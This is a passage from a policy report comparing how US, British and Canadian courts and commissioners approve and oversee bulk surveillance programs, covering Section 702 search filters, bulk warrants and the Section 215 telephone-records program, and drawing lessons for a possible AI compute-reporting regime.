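An FBI analyst's search for a foreign target could return thousands of messages. An "advanced filter function" in the FBI's system let the analyst choose one of the target's contacts from a drop-down menu and read that person's messages. If the contact was an American, the analyst had in effect searched for an American without the approval, written reason or record that the rules require.

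The Justice Department learned of this in 2024, according to Savage and Barnes (2026). It concluded that using the filter counted as a new search of the raw data. The FBI turned the function off, but it had not kept the records needed to work out how many Americans' messages analysts had read this way, or why.

The court knew about the filter when it approved the program on March 18, 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board quotes the court's finding that the FBI "seems to be improving" its use of the search standard. The finding was reasonable given the audits the court had, but auditors could check only the searches the FBI had logged. The Brennan Center argues that the reported improvement therefore can't be taken at face value.

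The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had more success with the drug-trafficking certification it had refused a month earlier. In its March opinion, the court said it was "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected would not be foreign intelligence, because the targets need not have any link to a foreign power. The amended procedures for NSA and the CIA highlight the stricter test for information about Americans. The court identified the problem from the documents and got a change within about two months, before the collection began.

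### March 2026: approval with an objection

The court's next yearly ruling is still secret, so it is worth separating what documents establish from what anonymous people have told reporters.

A letter from the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee confirms that the Justice Department gave Congress a classified FISC opinion and order dated March 17, 2026. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, includes the letter's text. The administration sent lawmakers unclassified talking points, which several news organizations obtained. According to the talking points, the court approved the program for another year but found that the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies." The capabilities differed from agency to agency. Nextgov reports that the government had until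 April 16 to appeal or correct the problem. The statute allows 30 days to correct a defect, and April 16 is exactly 30 days after the ruling, so the court probably issued a formal correction order along with its approval.

All further detail comes from people who spoke anonymously. One told Savage and Barnes that the dispute concerned filters that narrow the results of a search about a foreigner to particular people who communicated with that foreigner. The court reportedly ruled that using such a filter to find an American's messages counts as a search for an American. The agencies would have to rebuild the filters to follow the rules for those searches or, apparently, stop using them. The same person said the problem resembled the earlier one at the FBI but extended across the intelligence agencies and included a second FBI tool.

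According to another anonymous account, in the Daily Herald's *Powerful surveillance program faces obstacles as renewal deadline looms*, the government left the filters out of its totals because it did not consider them searches. If that is right, the 7,413 figure for 2025 is too low by an amount that nobody outside the government can determine. The gap might be small, since the filters were not designed for finding Americans.

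The evidence that the government appealed is thinner. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) cites one anonymous person who said the Justice Department was appealing, and credits The New York Times with reporting it first. No outcome is public. FISA generally allows collection to continue during an appeal, although the appeals court must decide within 60 days whether the government has to begin the correction in the meantime. So the public doesn't know whether the agencies have rebuilt the filters, turned them off or kept using them.

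People who broadly agree on these facts draw opposite conclusions. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told reporters the ruling was a sign that oversight was working. The Brennan Center points to violations that continued and spread after the Justice Department had shut down one such tool. Wyden (2026) told fellow senators that the ruling describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans, and set out the details in a classified letter. Wyden has long opposed the program in its present form, but he is also one of the few commentators who know what the ruling contains.

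Gerstell has a point, because the court objected to a technical detail that a clerical review would have missed. But the Justice Department had recognized the same kind of problem in 2024, and the agencies could have checked their other tools for it then. It apparently took another ruling to make them address it.

### The missed publication deadline

The administration missed the Senate committee leaders' May deadline and then the statutory one. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the 180-day limit for releasing significant FISC opinions ran out on September 13.

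Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff then gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General until November 6 to explain the delay and name the officials responsible, according to *Senators* (2026), a VPN review site's account of a WIRED story. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the administration is breaking the law. On November 24 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, sued ODNI for the opinion after getting no response to its October request under the Freedom of Information Act.

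The delay weakens one of the main safeguards of programmatic approval. People whose messages the FBI reads through a filter will almost never find out, so the published opinion is usually the only way for outsiders to learn that the court found a fault. In this case, earlier publication might also have helped Congress judge how far to trust the figures that officials were using to argue for renewal.

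### Should each search need a warrant?

One federal judge has agreed with reformers that the Constitution generally requires officials to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for an American's messages.

Federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only afterward that some of its evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew his plea, failed to have the evidence excluded, pleaded guilty again and appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes what followed.

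The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, is one of the three that have allowed incidental collection without a warrant. In the same 2019 decision, however, it treated a later search for an American's messages as a separate event that must also be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The court reasoned that a large store of messages that officials can search at will begins to resemble a general warrant, the open-ended permission to search that the amendment was meant to prevent. The judges did not know enough about the searches to rule on them, so they sent the case back to the trial court.

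The trial judge ruled that such searches presumptively need a warrant. Just Security dates the public version of that ruling to January 21, 2025. The government relied on the foreign intelligence exception, which applies when a search's purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement and requiring a warrant would likely hinder the collection of urgent information. The judge accepted that the searches met the first condition but not the second, because the FBI had run them over many months and the government could not explain how getting a warrant would have frustrated them. The judge also found the searches unreasonable even if the exception applied.

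The judge still let the evidence against Hasbajrami stand, because the agents had followed procedures that the FISC had approved and could not have known in 2011 that they needed a warrant. The FISC's approval can therefore protect the government's evidence even when another court later finds the search unconstitutional.

The FISC weighed the program as a whole and reached the opposite conclusion about warrants, while the judge in New York looked at one man's case and could see that nothing about it was urgent. If the Second Circuit agrees with the trial judge, agencies could follow FISC-approved procedures and still have evidence thrown out in New York. The Second Circuit heard the second appeal on April 28, 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), which joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation in filing a brief that supported a warrant requirement. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

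Supporters of a warrant argue that the government should not get Americans' messages through a foreign target when it would need probable cause to collect them directly. They can also point out that written rules, internal approval and yearly review did not prevent hundreds of thousands of improper searches.

The government's best reply is that officials often search for an American to find out whether there is a threat, before they have probable cause. The search may also concern a victim rather than a suspect. If foreign hackers attack a hospital, for example, a search for its name might show how they got in. The oversight board's staff credit searches about Americans with helping to avert several threats to lives and infrastructure. FBI Director Kash Patel has argued that a warrant requirement would not work for real-time searches.

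The number of searches is a real but manageable objection to requiring warrants. The FBI used 7,413 search terms in 2025, about 29 times the number of proposed surveillance and search applications the FISC received that year. Requiring a warrant only to read an American's messages, and not to check whether any exist, would produce fewer cases. Congress could also write exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent. Probable cause is a harder problem, because extra staff could not produce the evidence needed for some useful searches. When the House last voted on a warrant requirement, in 2024, the amendment failed on a tie.

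A warrant requirement would not by itself have solved the filter problem either. Officials who believe that choosing a name from a menu is not a search won't apply for a warrant first. Goitein wants Congress to define a search by its purpose, so that the term covers any method of finding an American's information, wherever the agency keeps it. That definition would help under either model of approval.

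### How long correction took

| Problem | When the court knew | When it approved a fix | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic messages in upstream bundles | May 2011 | November 2011 | 7 months |
| NSA's barred searches of upstream data | October 2016 | April 2017 | 6 months |
| FBI searches without separate records or reasons | March 2018 (filing) | September 2019 | 17 months |
| Broad drug-trafficking targets | by December 2024 | April 2025 | at least 4 months |
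| Filters that escaped the search rules | by March 2025 | outcome not public | over 20 months, if still unresolved |

When the government did not appeal, the court usually obtained a fix within about half a year of learning about a problem, which is fairly quick for a change to a large secret program. The longer delays came before the court knew. It approved upstream collection for about three years without understanding it, and then relied for up to five years on a ban that NSA was breaking.

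Demand Progress' *Institutional Lack of Candor* stresses that the court relies on the government to report its own violations. In 2011 and 2016 the decisive information came from the government, and Justice Department reviewers recognized the problem with the first FBI filter. Internal oversight does find problems, but the court's knowledge depends on how hard the executive branch looks and how promptly it reports. The court complained about this in 2016.

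The court has been reluctant to stop collection while it waits for a fix. NSA kept acquiring bundles in 2011, the FBI kept searching during the 2019 appeal, and the court approved the program for another year in 2026 despite the objection to the filters. Collection under the drug certification, however, had not started, so refusing it did not interrupt anything. An approver probably has the most power before a program begins, when officials need its consent and do not yet depend on the data.

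Several of the faults also concerned searches of data the agencies already held. An approver of compute reporting would therefore need to know how officials look up a company in the database, as well as how the company's report gets into it. An automatic log that the approver could inspect without asking the agency would have exposed the FBI's filter much sooner than a yearly filing did.

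## British bulk warrants and Canadian class authorizations: a minister decides and a judge reviews

In Britain and Canada, intelligence agencies can also collect data under general approvals, but a minister makes the decision and a judge then reviews it. British law is closer to compute reporting than Section 702 is, because collection can begin without chosen targets. British law also requires a separate warrant for some searches that American officials run without one.

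### From the application to the judge

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* provides for several kinds of bulk warrant, which allow large-scale collection without named targets. A bulk interception warrant must mainly concern messages to or from people outside the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man). It can also cover "secondary data," which does not reveal what a message means but includes details such as its time and the accounts involved.

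Suppose GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wants to copy the traffic on an undersea cable. An official applies on behalf of the head of GCHQ to a Secretary of State, a senior minister. The application must describe the communications GCHQ wants but need not name any of the cable's users. The minister must decide personally and conclude that the warrant is necessary for national security. Preventing serious crime or protecting the economy can be an additional reason, but not the only one. The minister must also find the collection proportionate, meaning that the likely benefit justifies the intrusion.

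The warrant must state the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the material. The agency heads keep a list of these purposes, and the minister may approve an entry only if it is more detailed than a phrase like "national security." A parliamentary committee gets the list every three months, and the Prime Minister reviews it every year. However, the Act lets a single warrant include every purpose on the list. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the system, says in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) that the vast majority of bulk warrants do.

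If a foreign telecommunications company will probably have to help, the minister must consult it before issuing the warrant and consider how many users it has, what compliance would cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. Under Section 702, a company can object only after it receives a directive. Consulting companies first, as Britain does, seems better suited to compute reporting, because cloud providers know what their records can show and what it would cost to produce them.

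The warrant takes effect only if a Judicial Commissioner, a senior current or former judge, approves the minister's decision. It then lasts six months, half as long as a Section 702 approval, and both the minister and a Commissioner must approve each renewal. Both must also approve any operational purpose added while the warrant is in force. In an urgent case the minister can add one alone, but a Commissioner must rule on it within three working days.

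### How much the judge leaves to the minister

The Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity, proportionality and the operational purposes, applying the principles a court would use in judicial review. In English law, a court conducting judicial review checks whether the official understood the law, considered the right things and reached a conclusion that a reasonable person in the same position could reach. Courts examine a decision more closely when it interferes with a right such as privacy. The Act also requires Commissioners to take enough care to meet their own privacy duties, which include considering whether something less intrusive would work.

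Even so, the Commissioner reviews the minister's reasons rather than deciding the matter afresh. If a minister approves collection from ten cables and gives sound reasons, a Commissioner who would have picked eight should probably approve all ten. A judge who reviewed a compute threshold this way might have to accept 10²⁵ FLOP despite preferring 10²⁶, if the minister had explained what the lower threshold would add.

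There is a decent case for this restraint, since ministers answer to Parliament for their choices and usually know more about the threats. But it makes the quality of the minister's reasoning very important, because that is mostly what the Commissioner reviews.

A Judicial Commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give the minister written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners, to decide instead, unless the Investigatory Powers Commissioner was the one who refused.

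### Collecting first and choosing later

GCHQ can collect data before choosing its selectors, which NSA cannot do under Section 702. Collection under the British warrant is therefore bulk by the test American officials use.

The other large difference is proportionality. When the FISA court balances interests under the Fourth Amendment, it counts only the privacy of people the amendment protects. The British Act makes proportionality an explicit condition of the warrant and applies it to everything the warrant authorizes, whoever is affected.

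How much this helps depends on how broadly the agency states its aims. An agency whose warrant lists every operational purpose can claim the benefits of all of them, and a minister could justify a great deal of intrusion by pointing to national security as a whole. IPCO was satisfied that the purposes in the bulk warrants it received in 2024 met the statutory test, but it was asking the government whether those for interception could be more specific. Nobody had ever applied to modify a purpose, which IPCO thought might mean that some descriptions were too general. It also acknowledged that the agencies may need broad purposes to respond quickly to a crisis.

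### The second warrant

After collection, GCHQ may select material for examination only if doing so is necessary for a purpose in the warrant and proportionate in the circumstances. It normally also needs a targeted examination warrant to look for the contents of messages to or from a person known to be in the British Islands. This warrant, too, requires a minister's decision and a Commissioner's approval. Commissioners considered 104 of these warrants for intercepted material in 2024 and approved them all.

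The British rule is close to what American reformers want for searches of Section 702 data, although it depends on where a person is and the American proposals depend on whether the person is a U.S. person. It also avoids the main difficulty with the American proposals, the need for probable cause. A British warrant requires necessity and proportionality, so it could in principle cover the victim of a cyberattack as well as a suspect. If a target abroad arrives in Britain, or turns out to have been there all along, the Act lets a senior officer authorize the agency to keep selecting that person's messages for up to five working days.

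The protection covers the content of messages but not secondary data, so analysts can search that data for someone in Britain without the second warrant. A compute report that gives a customer's identity, usage, dates and location looks much more like secondary data than like a message. If a legislature copied the British rule word for word, officials could probably look up any domestic company without going back to a judge.

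### Why the European Court allowed bulk interception

The leading European ruling on whether bulk interception can ever be lawful is *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided on May 25, 2021. Campaign groups and journalists had complained about the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the law Britain had before the 2016 Act.

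The court did not ban bulk interception. Milford (2021), a barrister from the same chambers as the British government's counsel, explains that states have wide discretion over the type of interception system they need, but less over whether its safeguards are adequate. The judges accepted that bulk interception can uncover unidentified threats, so they considered prior suspicion, a standard requirement in criminal investigations, less relevant.

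The court asked for "end-to-end safeguards" instead. An agency intrudes on someone's privacy a little when it copies a stream of traffic and much more when an analyst reads that person's messages, so the court wanted protection to increase at each stage. Its eight criteria for judging a bulk system include the grounds for authorization, the rules for selecting and examining material, limits on storage, and independent supervision and review.

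The court found three fundamental defects in the old British law:

1. A minister issued the warrants, and nobody independent of the government approved them.
2. Applications did not say what categories of selectors the agency would use. The court did not expect an approver to read through thousands of phone numbers and email addresses, but the approver should at least know what kinds of identifiers the agency would search for.
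3. Analysts could use a selector tied to an identifiable person without prior internal approval. The court wanted the agency to record why each such selector was necessary and proportionate, and to have someone check this before the search.

The old system therefore violated the right to privacy. It also violated freedom of expression because it did too little to protect journalists' sources. Voorhoof (2021) notes in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that Britain had by then updated its rules through the 2016 Act.

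Judicial Commissioners remedy the first defect. The Act's original wording less clearly fixes the other two. It requires operational purposes, but it does not expressly require an application to list categories of selectors, or a second person to approve each selector tied to an individual. Codes of practice and internal rules can fill such gaps. Commissioners now also approve searches of bulk material that aim to identify journalists' sources or confidential journalistic material.

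The third safeguard is arguably weak, because one of the analyst's colleagues can satisfy it, but it would have been useful against the FBI's unlogged filters.

### Approving a category of datasets

In 2024 Parliament went further toward programmatic approval for some bulk personal datasets, which are collections of information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies. Under the 2016 Act, an agency that wants to keep and examine such a dataset needs a warrant from a minister and a Commissioner's approval, either for that dataset or for a class of datasets. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 added an easier route for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, which might include a published directory.

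Under this route, the head of an agency, or someone acting for them, describes a category of datasets and concludes that any dataset fitting the description would meet the low-privacy test. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews that conclusion. Once the Commissioner approves the category, the agency can authorize individual datasets within it without further judicial approval, but it must still find each one necessary and proportionate. The Commissioner's decision is therefore mainly about the limits of the category, and no minister takes part in choosing the datasets within it.

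A vague boundary would let the agency decide for itself which data are harmless. Shortly before the new rules took effect in October 2024, the agencies showed IPCO some draft applications, and IPCO raised concerns about how they defined the categories. The government's draft guidance also suggested that the intended use of a dataset might affect people's expectation of privacy, and gave building and testing machine-learning models as an example. IPCO agreed that use was relevant but warned that, depending on the model's purpose, this could raise that expectation.

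A compute threshold is a number, so a judge can see roughly where the boundary lies. The intended use of the reports is harder to confine. A company might reasonably accept safety officials knowing its total usage but object strongly to trade negotiators seeing the same figure.

Parliament also created a warrant for examining datasets that stay with a third party. Both a minister and a Commissioner must approve it. IPCO says that auditing the agencies' access to these datasets may be technically impossible in many cases, or undesirable because it would leave a trail of the people the agencies are interested in. That could weaken oversight, even though leaving the records where they are sounds less intrusive. A government that searched compute records on cloud providers' own systems could have the same problem.

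### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired superior-court judge who works part-time, reviews authorizations for two agencies. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects important computer systems. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) investigates threats to national security. Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on a blog about Canadian signals intelligence, explains that authorizations take effect only if the Commissioner approves them and last up to 12 months. CSIS can ask for longer, such as five years, to keep a foreign dataset.

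A minister (or sometimes the director of CSIS) authorizes the activities and gives written reasons. The Commissioner then decides whether those reasons are reasonable, which Canadian courts take to mean justified, transparent and intelligible. As in Britain, the judge reviews the decision rather than making a new one.

The rules for datasets about Canadians combine approval of a class with approval of individual datasets. The minister defines a class of datasets and the Commissioner reviews it. CSIS may then collect a dataset that it reasonably believes belongs to the class, but it needs authorization from the Federal Court to keep it. Britain's category system has no such step. Canada's version suits data that officials cannot describe until they have seen them, such as compute reports.

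The *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) gives a good example of what can be rejected under a reasonableness test. CSIS employees and their sources may commit certain acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as those an undercover officer needs to gain trust, if the acts fall within an approved class. In 2025 the minister authorized nine classes. The Commissioner approved the eight that had been accepted before and rejected the new one.

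The law forbids some acts outright, including injuring or detaining people. The minister repeated those limits without explaining how they applied to the offenses in the new class, so employees could not be sure which acts the class covered. The minister also did not consider the effect on institutions such as universities and the press. The test may leave the minister some discretion, but it is fairly strict about requiring reasons.

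The Commissioner can also shorten an authorization. In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years but had not supplied information about an incident in which it kept Canadian-related information for too long. The Commissioner gave it one year, and CSIS got a renewal in 2025 after answering his questions satisfactorily. In another renewal that year, the Commissioner approved the request but noted that CSIS had searched the dataset so rarely in five years that it was harder to believe the data were likely to help. Anyone renewing a compute-reporting scheme could usefully ask how often officials had used the reports.

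All the Commissioner's decisions are public, with redactions. They include remarks, which raise concerns without affecting the result, and later decisions record how the agencies responded. CSE used to tell the minister that it "may" incidentally acquire information about Canadians, but now says that it "will," after the Commissioner remarked that applications should reflect reality. CSE has also changed the login notice on its own systems to tell users that it may collect their information for cybersecurity, and has recommended similar notices to other organizations.

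The Canadian Commissioner's main handicap is incomplete information. The law gives the Commissioner everything the minister had except Cabinet confidences, even though the minister may have relied on them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner faced a similar problem in 2023, when the then Foreign Secretary refused to provide certain Foreign Office assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024.

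### What few refusals mean

Both systems approve nearly everything, though Canada's Commissioner more often cuts something out.

| Decisions | Considered | Approved in full | Approved in part or with conditions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bulk interception, 2024 | 27 | 27 | – | 0 |
| UK bulk acquisition of communications data, 2024 | 24 | 24 | – | 0 |
| UK bulk equipment interference (hacking), 2024 | 29 | 29 | – | 0 |
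| UK bulk personal datasets, class warrants, 2024 | 90 | 89 | – | 1 |
| UK bulk personal datasets, specific warrants, 2024 | 69 | 69 | – | 0 |
| Canada, all authorizations, 2025 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada, all authorizations, 2021–2025 | 58 | 48 | 9 | 1 |

British Commissioners refused 13 of more than 7,200 applications in 2024, or about 0.2%, across all the powers they review, including ordinary targeted warrants. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* presented a similarly low number of refusals in 2023 as a sign of careful applications and rigorous review.

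The refusal rate alone can't establish that, because it is the share of applications with a serious fault multiplied by the share of those faults that the judge catches. A rate of 0.2% could mean that 2% of applications had serious faults and judges caught a tenth of them, or that only 0.2% did and judges caught every one.

There are also too few bulk decisions to conclude much from them. If each bulk interception application had a 5% chance of refusal, all 27 would still be approved about a quarter of the time. Many of the 27 were probably renewals, because a warrant that runs all year needs about two decisions.

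Some direct evidence suggests that review improves British applications. Commissioners asked for outside clarification in 93 cases in 2024, and in most of them the applicant won approval by supplying enough information or revising the application. Those 93 cases are seven times the number of refusals, but only a little over 1% of the caseload. The count excludes work that agencies do beforehand because they expect questions, and early advice such as IPCO's comments on the draft dataset categories. The FISA court's 39% rate of changes and refusals in 2025 is far higher, but it includes modifications of every size.

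The Judicial Commissioners' workload gives some reason to doubt that they have enough time to challenge a government department's view of what is necessary. In October 2024 IPCO cut their number from 15 to 13, each working 80 days a year. At the 2024 caseload, that is about seven decisions for each day a Commissioner works, before any time spent on inspections. Lawyers, inspectors and a panel of technology experts help them, and bulk warrants presumably get much more attention than the average, but time is still limited.

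Canada has better evidence of scrutiny because outsiders can read the decisions. In five years the Commissioners declined to approve 10 of 58 authorizations as submitted, about 17%. The 14 decisions of 2025 also contained 33 remarks, many of which will probably affect later applications. Wark, in *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key*, argues that the Commissioner's job is to make sure decision-makers get it right, not to obstruct them. On that view, a working system should produce a high approval rate.

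The remarks can also be read less favorably, since each records a concern that was not serious enough to stop anything. IPCO similarly thought some descriptions of operational purposes might be too general, but its Commissioners approved all 27 bulk interception warrants. They may well have been right to, given the test they had to apply. Review in both countries seems likely to catch poor explanations and badly drawn classes fairly well, but much less likely to make a minister collect less when the paperwork is good.

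Inspections are another way to judge approvals, and they make Britain's Commissioners less dependent on self-reporting than the FISA court is. IPCO carried out 36 inspections of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence in 2024. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes a finding from IPCO's next annual report, published on October 29, 2026. GCHQ had wrongly linked phone numbers or online accounts to terrorism suspects because an unusual app made its method for discovering new targets unreliable. Officers stopped five people at ports or airports as a result. IPCO said GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem, and a judge reading a warrant application is unlikely to have foreseen it either.

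The second finding, which is harder to excuse, was that GCHQ had lost track of thousands of USB sticks, hard drives and other storage devices, some of which may hold data from interception or hacking. IPCO said it had raised the underlying issues several years earlier. GCHQ has since described the problem as poor record-keeping and says it has acted on all the recommendations.

Before issuing a bulk interception warrant under the 2016 Act, the minister must be satisfied that arrangements are in place to store the intercepted material securely. The Judicial Commissioner can consider those arrangements when reviewing proportionality but does not have to make a separate finding on them. Compute reports would put many companies' commercial secrets in one government database, so a law on compute reporting should probably require the judge to approve the storage arrangements.

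## The US telephone-records program: one court order for everyone's call records

Between 2006 and 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered certain American telephone companies to send the NSA a daily copy of nearly all their customers' call records. The companies sent these records without an analyst first choosing a target, which Section 702 requires. The vast majority of the records were of calls within the United States. The program is probably the closest American precedent for a court ordering companies to report on all their customers. Like compute reports, the records contained roughly the information on a customer's bill.

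According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), each record NSA received included the phone numbers involved and the date, time and length of the call. The records did not include names or what was said, and the companies removed mobile phone locations at NSA's request. The government could still find out who used a number with a reverse directory or a subpoena. NSA could keep the records for five years.

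### How "relevant" came to cover every call

Like Section 702, the program grew out of the secret surveillance that President Bush ordered in 2001. NSA collected the contents of some international calls and emails, as well as telephone and internet records in bulk. After the New York Times revealed the collection of contents in December 2005, the phone companies grew uneasy about handing over records voluntarily. USA Today reporters were already looking into the records collection. The government therefore wanted a court order that would compel the companies to provide the records.

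The government chose the "business records" provision of FISA. When Congress enacted the provision in 1998, it covered only four kinds of business, such as vehicle rental and storage companies. The FBI also needed specific facts suggesting that the records were about a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act removed both limits in 2001 and let the FBI seek "any tangible things" for a terrorism investigation. In March 2006 Congress added a test weaker than the 1998 one: the FBI had to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the items were relevant to an authorized investigation.

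Two months later the government told the FISC that everyone's call records met this test. It argued that terrorists' calls were among billions of others, and nobody knew which ones they were. Analysts could find them by tracing a suspect's contacts, but only if they could search an archive of everyone's calls. The government concluded that the whole archive was relevant, though it conceded that a substantial portion of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. This argument has no obvious limit, because almost any collection of records is more useful for finding an unknown person when it is complete.

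The government relied heavily on a 2004 decision in which the FISC had allowed NSA to collect internet records in bulk. But that program covered only certain channels that were relatively likely to carry terrorism-related messages. The government's memorandum did not discuss the difference. It also left out three other difficulties:

- Section 215 let the FBI obtain records, but these would go to NSA.
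- A company that receives a demand for business records normally hands over what it already has, whereas these orders covered calls that customers had not yet made.
- The Electronic Communications Privacy Act barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order was not one of them. The government did not raise this with the court until late 2008.

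Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on May 24, 2006, one day after the date on the memorandum, though he may well have seen a draft earlier. In a ten-page order, he listed the findings the statute required and set rules for using the records, but he did not explain why all the records were relevant. The court then renewed the program about every 90 days. Each time, it issued a main order containing the rules and a separate order to each company, which the company had to keep secret. No judge explained the legal reasoning in any opinion, even a secret one, until August 2013, two months after The Guardian revealed the program using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

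### Suspicion before a search

The court's main protection applied after collection. An analyst could not search the database for a phone number until a designated NSA official had found a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organization named in the court's order. The official had to point to specific facts, but this standard is easier to meet than probable cause. For example, a number would qualify if intelligence reports showed that someone had emailed a known suspect to further a terrorist plot, and another report gave the number as that person's.

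Seven officials could approve phone numbers in 2006, and 22 could by 2014. An approval lasted a year, or about six months if an American was thought to use the number. As with a traditional FISA order, officials could not base suspicion of an American solely on activity protected by the First Amendment, but they could count attendance at a rally or a place of worship as one reason among others.

The program therefore separated two decisions that a traditional warrant combines. A judge approved collecting the records without suspicion of anyone, and an NSA official then had to find suspicion before searching them. The weakness was that a search also covered the records of people other than the suspect.

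### How one number led to 420,000 others

Analysts called an approved number a "seed" and could follow its contacts outward for three steps, or "hops." The board's example assumes that every number has 75 contacts who have not already appeared:

- The first hop reaches 75 numbers.
- The second reaches 75 × 75 = 5,625 more.
- The third reaches 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 more.

If each number has *k* new contacts, the *n*th hop from a seed adds *k*ⁿ numbers. With about 300 seeds a year, the board estimated that three hops would reach more than 120 million numbers. That estimate is probably too high, because people who call each other tend to have contacts in common. A busy office or shop would raise the total, although NSA removed some high-volume numbers.

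In 2012 the FISC approved an automated system that ran these searches for every approved seed and put the results in a separate database, which NSA called the "corporate store." Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose without suspicion about the number they searched. The court's orders did not require NSA to log those searches. So the suspicion test, which government lawyers had described as the cornerstone of the privacy rules, did not protect people linked to a suspect only through other people's calls. The board recommended applying the test to the corporate store as well.

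### What the court discovered in 2009

In January 2009, Justice Department officials learned at an NSA briefing that NSA had been breaking the suspicion rule every day since the program came under the court's authority. NSA software compared each day's incoming call records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11%, had passed the suspicion test. NSA's reports to the court had described the list inaccurately since August 2006.

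NSA said that some of its staff thought the court's rules applied only to "archived" data, not to records still arriving. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity," since it would have let NSA avoid the rules by choosing when to archive data. NSA also admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

In other violations, 31 analysts searched the records over five days in April 2008 using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had approved, without realizing which database they were searching. NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software, but two analysts then used another 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. In February 2009, NSA found a second automated tool that had been searching for unapproved numbers since May 2006.

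In his order of March 2, 2009, Walton noted that nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation, which would ordinarily be enough for a judge to refuse the application. The court had approved the program anyway because officials swore that it was vital and because strict rules were supposed to limit access to the data. Walton concluded that NSA had "so frequently and systemically violated" those rules that they had never functioned effectively.

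He nevertheless let the collection continue, citing the government's repeated statements about national security and the court's earlier rulings that the program was lawful if NSA followed the rules. But he barred NSA from searching the records for intelligence unless the court approved each request. The government had to identify the number and give the facts behind its suspicion. If someone's life was in imminent danger, NSA could search first and tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

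This was a strong remedy, even though it did not interrupt collection. NSA kept all the data but could no longer use it freely. A judge overseeing compute reports could impose the same restriction on an agency that misused them, without telling cloud providers to stop reporting.

Judges approved searches this way for about six months. In June the government reported that NSA had put search results, including information about Americans, in a database that other agencies could open. In response, Walton required a weekly list of everything NSA shared from the program. On September 3, after a review of the whole system, he accepted more detailed rules and let NSA officials approve numbers again.

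His confidence may have been premature. NSA told the court about several more instances of mishandled data that same month, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A November court order cited by Donohue records that NSA had sent search results to an email list of 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had the required training.

Later violations were mostly smaller. The board counted ten types between late 2009 and late 2013. In one, a phone company changed its software and began sending NSA large quantities of customers' credit card numbers, which nobody had asked for. It took more than six months to reduce these to a handful each month. A cloud provider that automated its compute reports could easily make the same kind of mistake.

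The board saw no evidence of bad faith and blamed the violations on the program's size and technical complexity. That seems right, but the violations lasted more than two years because the judges could rely only on NSA's own description of its software.

### The return of court approval in 2014

After the Snowden disclosures, President Obama directed NSA to search the records only after a judge had found reasonable suspicion about the number, except in a true emergency (Justice Department, 2014). He also limited searches to two hops. The board had suggested the milder step of having the court review NSA's decisions after analysts had used them.

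The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Granting the Government's Motion to Amend the Court's Primary Order* (2014) approved both changes on February 5. The judge had no concerns about the two-hop limit, because a number three steps from a suspect is less likely to be connected to terrorism. In the board's example, the limit would cut the numbers reached by one search from about 427,600 to 5,700.

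The judge hesitated to take on the task of approving each phone number. Under FISA, an agency normally applies the privacy rules and the court supervises, but the government was asking the court to apply one of the rules itself. The judge could have refused, but judges already decide whether facts meet a legal standard when they consider warrants, and having a disinterested person decide should reduce mistaken searches. The court agreed on the condition that the volume of requests stayed close to its existing level. In an emergency, the NSA director could approve a number first and seek the court's approval within seven days. If the court disagreed, it could order NSA to destroy the results and recall any reports based on them.

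Published figures show how many phone numbers were involved. Fox News reported the 2012 total, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2014) published the 2013 figure. The office's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* (2015, 2016) gives the later figures.

| Year | Numbers or other identifiers approved | Who approved them |
|---|---|---|
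| 2012 | 288 | NSA |
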